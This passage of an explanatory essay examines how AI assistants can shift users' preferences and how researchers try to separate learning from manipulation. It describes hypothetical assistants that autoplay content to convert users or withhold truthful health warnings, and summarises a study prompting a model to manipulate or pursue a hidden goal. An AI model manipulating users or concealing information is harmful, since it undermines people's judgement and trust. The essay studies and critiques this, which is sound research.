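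They also suggest letting people's reward functions judge changes of preference directly. Diana could then say that she wants to become someone who exercises, and Bob could say that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. These meta-preferences would distinguish the two cases, but an AI might be able to influence the meta-preferences too.

Other rules for combining preferences have not clearly done better. In a preliminary attempt, Carroll and colleagues treated a person's selves as members of a society and applied standard rules for aggregating welfare, such as maximising the total or favouring the worst off, but did not find that this made the AI's influence more desirable. They are also confident that minimising the largest regret of any self would have problems, because comparing regrets again requires a common scale.

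These arguments support at most the conclusion that preferences and their dynamics don't by themselves determine what an AI should do. They leave open the possibility that an assistant could behave acceptably. Carroll and colleagues note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and they hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

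Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw a less cautious lesson when they say that robustness reduces alignment to triviality unless designers add some structure for evaluating preference changes. Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD isn't always trivial, but Kanwal and Tran are right that it often permits nothing useful. They also object that DR-MDPs ignore the different layers of a person's values. A DR-MDP can include both short-term wants and lasting commitments in θ, but it doesn't distinguish between them, so it can't represent Diana's wish for peace as a passing want and her wish to be fit as a commitment. Kanwal and Tran's own constraints don't avoid the normative choice either, because designers still have to set the limits.

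A more radical response is to stop measuring benefit by preferences. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. The paper therefore defines a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Under this definition, a viewer's satisfaction alone would no longer count in favour of autoplay, and the assistant would have value only if the evening left people more capable of living well.

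In a DR-MDP, this is close to privileged reward, with flourishing in place of θ*. It avoids choosing among a person's successive preferences, but somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how to trade them off. Ruan deliberately gives no formula and says that the normative choices should come first, including who has the authority to make them. In Derek's case, much would depend on those choices, because becoming a poet might develop the capability he valued most but ruin his enjoyment of everything else.

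## Telling learning from manipulation

When developers choose among a person's successive preferences, how each one came about seems relevant. A pianist who gives up the piano because she has learnt something seems different from one whom an assistant has manipulated into giving it up. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong wanted to distinguish these cases but conjectured that the causal graph alone probably doesn't contain enough information to do so.

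### Two stories with the same model

Suppose the assistant in the worked example stops autoplaying and instead tells people, truthfully, that piano practice is damaging their wrists, then suggests a series for the evening. As before, 40% of people want to play the piano regardless of the news, 30% give it up because of the news, and 30% would have preferred a series anyway. An evening with the news is worth 0 under u and 10 under v, the same as an evening of autoplay.

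The graph and the response types are also the same, so delivering the news has a naive score of 6 and stratified and path-specific scores of 3. Lessons still score 4.5, so an assistant using either protective method will book lessons and keep quiet about the wrists. Most people would be glad that such an assistant doesn't autoplay series, but appalled that it withholds the news.

Any rule that uses only this model must treat autoplay and the news the same way, so telling them apart requires information that the model leaves out. For this example, the argument goes further than Armstrong's conjecture because it covers the equations and probabilities as well as the graph.

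A richer model could tell the two stories apart, but its arrows wouldn't show which influence is acceptable. A truthful assistant gives the warning only if practice is damaging someone's wrists, so the modeller could add a variable for the wrists and draw wrists → A → W. Autoplay doesn't depend on anyone's wrists, and neither does a false warning. But an assistant that autoplays series only for lonely people, because they get hooked more easily, has a graph of the same shape, loneliness → A → W. To approve of one and not the other, the modeller has to know something the graph doesn't contain, which is that damaged wrists are a reason to stop practising and loneliness isn't a reason to get hooked on a series.

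Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with Bob and Diana, whose models are identical except for the story attached to them. They also imagine a single model in which the AI is randomly assigned one of the two at the start. If the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any objective the designers choose will make it treat at least one of them wrongly. Designers could write a separate objective for each of these simple cases, but a social media feed may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once.

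The preferences in Bob's and Diana's cases differ in content. In the wrist example, however, people move from the same u to the same v as with autoplay, and only how they get there differs. A list of good and bad preferences would therefore not be enough to tell learning from manipulation.

### Reaching the same conclusion sooner

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing the AI's influence with the person's own progress. Suppose that someone left alone would gradually become convinced that a preference W* is right for them. An action a helps them learn if, at time t,

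P_t(W* | a) > P_t(W* | ∅)

where P_t is the probability that the person gives to W* at that time.

One pianist's wrists will hurt so much within a year that she will decide to stop, so her W* is v. If a month from now she would give v a probability of 30% without the news and 80% with it, the news has helped her learn. Another pianist would stay convinced of u if left alone, so her W* is u. If autoplay lowers the probability she gives to u from 90% to 20%, the test counts it as interference rather than learning.

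The test fails if the damage is painless until it is too late to repair. A pianist who would never have noticed the damage would have stayed convinced of u, so telling her about it counts as interference, even though she needs the news more than the pianist with sore wrists does. Any shortcut to a conclusion the person would have reached anyway also passes the test. For example, an assistant that gets someone hooked on TV series at forty would count as helping them learn if they were going to lose interest in the piano at sixty.

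After talking to Armstrong, the commenter realised that Armstrong had meant learning that improves the final conclusion. The commenter wasn't sure that this was desirable.

### Incentive and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and identifies four elements they depend on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

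An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. This incentive can be present in learning as well as manipulation. It explains what is wrong with the naive assistant, which gains 3 points by converting pianists, but the same assistant also gains 3 points from conversions when it delivers the news about wrists. A program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning also has an incentive to change what its students believe, and would be useless without one. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training data.

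Intent is narrower. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind or that its designers are any less responsible. Ashton's definition, which they discuss, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it.

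They also suggest testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose autoplay no longer converted anyone. Autoplay's naive score would fall from 6 to 3, and the naive assistant would switch to lessons, so the conversions were part of why it chose autoplay. The stratified assistant that chose autoplay because viewers valued it at 20 would still choose it, because the conversions were only a side effect.

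This test separates deliberate influence from accidental influence, but it doesn't separate manipulation from teaching. The naive assistant would also stop delivering the news about wrists if it changed nobody's mind, and even a conscientious doctor might stop giving a warning that no patient ever heeded.

Intent is also hard to establish. Most definitions require access to the system's model of the world and its objective, and both are hard to determine in language models. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out random actions, would count as a manipulator.

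### Concealment and harm

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't.

This distinguishes the two stories if the assistant openly explains its warning but presents autoplay as just a convenience. It is less useful when people know about the influence and it changes them anyway. Even if the developers put a notice on every episode saying that autoplay tends to make people give up their hobbies, some pianists would still give up the piano. Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people can be manipulated even if they know about the manipulation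 and understand how it works.

Covertness can also be too broad a criterion for manipulation, since hardly anyone understands how a recommender chooses what to recommend. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Harm seems to matter most in the end. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. If we care most about her wrists, the news benefits her. But autoplay's effect on someone in the middle group is unclear. Compared with doing nothing, it harms her by the standard she had before and benefits her by the one she has now, so nobody can apply the definition without first choosing between the two standards.

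Manipulation may also be harmless, or even beneficial. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because many people never get round to opting out. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say that bypassing people's judgement harms them whatever the result.

### Influence through reasons

More recent definitions focus more on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

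The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes influencing people without their full awareness from using honest arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. However, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports that the definition varies between fields, and that in law it may mean inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend, which would include the warning about wrists.

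The two stories can be told apart by whether people's new preferences respond to reasons. Suppose the assistant later says that it misread the scans and everyone's wrists are fine. People who gave up the piano because of the news should want to play again. No such correction would restore the old preference in people whom autoplay converted, because their change wasn't based on a reason that could turn out to be false.

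But true statements can also manipulate. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, and you would relax if you heard they hadn't, but the selection of facts misleads you about how dangerous flying is. The definition also doesn't fit tastes well. A person who comes to love the cello by listening to it every evening can't point to evidence that convinced them, but few people would call this manipulation.

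Akbulut and colleagues tested their approach on Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India. In some conversations they told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in others they gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction. A control group read cards with one-sided information instead. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. This frequency did not consistently predict how successful the model was.

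A definition based on the process and one based on the outcome may therefore single out different conversations. The EU's AI Act also considers outcomes. It prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also includes changes due to legitimate arguments. It measures how strongly the AI influences the person, and has the limitation that Armstrong expected.

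Researchers have also used structural causal games, which extend causal models to several decision-makers, to formally define honest, deceptive and manipulative AI, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). These games can represent what each party wants as well as what causes what, so they can express more than Armstrong's graph. But any two stories with the same structure will still be classified the same way under a definition that uses only the structure of a game.

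### The person's part in the change

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, alignment researcher Nora Ammann calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person can't determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. Legitimacy then depends on how the change comes about, so the same new preference can be legitimate in one person and illegitimate in another.

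Her main example is a recommender that influences the tastes it is supposed to predict. The users play no active part in the change, and the order in which the recommender presents items makes it harder for them to change course. She also imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting what someone wants for dinner by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

A commenter who had worked on estimating natural preference shifts objected that recommenders don't always gain by making people predictable, because clickbait can win a click now and make the user less predictable later. The commenter also distinguished influence that a system plans from unplanned influence, as when optimising for the next click makes everyone's tastes more alike. Ammann replied that this distinction partly depends on what counts as the optimiser. An algorithm may not plan ahead at all,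 while economic pressure on the company that runs it pushes in the same direction as a plan would.

Her account explains what is wrong with an autoplay feature that starts the next episode before the viewer has decided to watch it. In the other story, a pianist who hears about her wrists can ask a doctor, get a second opinion or carry on playing. But the pianist didn't ask for the news and can't forget it, so someone who applied the account strictly might call even this change illegitimate. Children's education is an even harder case, because children decide little of what they learn.

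A person can also lose control gradually while formally keeping it. Suppose the assistant asks before every episode whether to continue, and each episode makes the person slightly keener on the next. They could stop at any time, but they are less and less likely to want to. Other changes seem legitimate because the person has given up the ability to change course. A woman might lend her television to a neighbour until Saturday so that she can't watch it if she changes her mind on Friday.

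### Asking people beforehand

People have preferences about which preferences to have, now or in future. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these meta-preferences. They add preference-change preferences, which concern how preferences form. For example, a person may be happy to lose interest in the piano because they discovered other music, but not because an app was designed to be hard to switch off.

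Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" and criticise counterfactual and path-specific methods for ignoring that users may like being changed. A recommender that could predict its effects should ask users for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

In the worked example, the developers could ask people whether they would want to hear about an injury if the news might put them off the piano, and whether they would want autoplay if it might do the same by getting them hooked on series. If most people said yes to the news and no to autoplay, the developers could treat the first influence as learning and the second as manipulation. The same method would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's.

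Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. For example, an assistant might spend a month showing pianists films that praise giving up the piano, then ask whether they would mind losing interest in it. The developers could ask for preferences about changes to meta-preferences, but the assistant might influence those too. Meta-preferences seem more stable than ordinary preferences, so they should be harder to change, though nobody knows how much harder.

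Meta-preferences should not always take priority. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strongly held preference, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical. People also often have no view about changes they have never imagined, such as how twenty years with an AI companion might change them.

### Asking people afterwards

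Another suggestion is to ask people later whether they approve of the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention this in addition to asking about meta-preferences, and it would help with people who can't imagine a change in advance. A pianist who was furious about the warning may be grateful for it when she sees a colleague's ruined hands.

An AI's influence can also produce the approval, so the more thoroughly an AI changes someone, the better it will do on this test. Alice's assistant soothes her worries about fast food until she endorses what it has done. The converted pianists would also approve of autoplay, since an evening of it is now worth 10 to them and a lesson only 1.

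Waiting before asking people whether they approve of a change helps if the influence wears off. Most of the persuasion by chatbots had faded when researchers contacted people five to ten months later, so the original conversation would affect a later answer less. But people who use an assistant every day don't have such a break. The developers could require approval both before and after the change, but this would rule out many good changes, as ParetoUD does by requiring that changes be acceptable under every reachable preference. Diana's nudges would not get her approval beforehand unless her wish to become fitter counted for more than her wish to be left alone.

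### Do people's deepest values change?

Some people reject the whole problem, arguing that a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, never change, or at least that people would never want to lose them. On this view, apparent changes of values are changes in instrumental values, which concern the means. The pianist always wanted both music and healthy hands, and she learned from the news that practice was a worse way to get them than she had thought. Learning a fact can't change a terminal value, because facts alone don't determine what is worth wanting. An AI could then be free to correct people's views about means as long as it left their terminal values intact.

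This works well for the wrists but not for autoplay. If the pianist's terminal value was enjoyment, she learnt through autoplay that there was a better source of it. If she valued music for its own sake, autoplay destroyed that value. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so we can't decide which changes to allow by claiming that some deeper value stayed the same.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, starts from the opposite premise, that realistic human values are malleable. A teenager who loves making noise with friends may become a drummer or a football fan, depending on whom he meets. It seems strange to say he valued drumming all along if he could just as easily have become a football fan.

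Defenders of fixed terminal values can accept that real people are confused and that their values drift, and argue that this is a reason to work out which values are terminal and protect those. But an AI would first have to identify them correctly, and if it made a mistake, it might preserve a passing enthusiasm for the rest of a person's life.

### Which mistake costs more

None of these tests is reliable, so an assistant will sometimes block a change people would have been right to welcome, and sometimes cause one it shouldn't. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* counts both as failures of alignment.

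The commenter on natural preference shifts thought it more important to limit the damage. The commenter acknowledged that judging an AI by the preferences people would have had without it may prevent some good changes, but argued that at least the AI's effect can't be arbitrarily bad. In the worked example, an assistant that maximises the stratified score never chooses an action that scores less than 2, the value of doing nothing. This is an advantage over the naive score, but the guarantee holds only on average. If autoplay were worth 20 to viewers, the assistant would choose it, and the middle group would get 0 by their counterfactual preference instead of 2. The guarantee also requires good estimates and a harmless default.

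The price is that the assistant keeps quiet about the wrists. Suppose that a proportion p of the changes it could cause are legitimate and bring an average benefit of b, while the rest do an average harm of h. If it can't tell them apart, causing them all is better than causing none when

p × b > (1 − p) × h

or p > h / (b + h). A pianist converted by autoplay loses a lesson worth 6 to her, so let h be 6. If saving someone's wrists is worth 24, the assistant should go ahead if more than 20% of the changes are legitimate. If the typical benefit is only 2, the threshold rises to 75%. The formula doesn't settle whose preferences should measure b and h, but it does show that the right amount of caution depends on what the assistant is for.

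An assistant that wrongly stays silent can often correct the mistake by speaking up later, though perhaps not before the damage becomes permanent. Wrongly changing a person's preference can be harder to undo, because the person may not want the old one back. A system with millions of users can also shift all their preferences in the same direction before anyone notices.

Some researchers have proposed the extreme precaution of treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that almost any AI in contact with people influences them, that much of its value may come from doing so, and that people can consent to it, as when someone asks a recommender to get them interested in maths. They favour making AI systems more transparent, whatever definition of manipulation people settle on. A system that has to explain what it is doing can still warn a pianist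 about her wrists, but it would have more trouble explaining why it automatically starts the next episode of a show.
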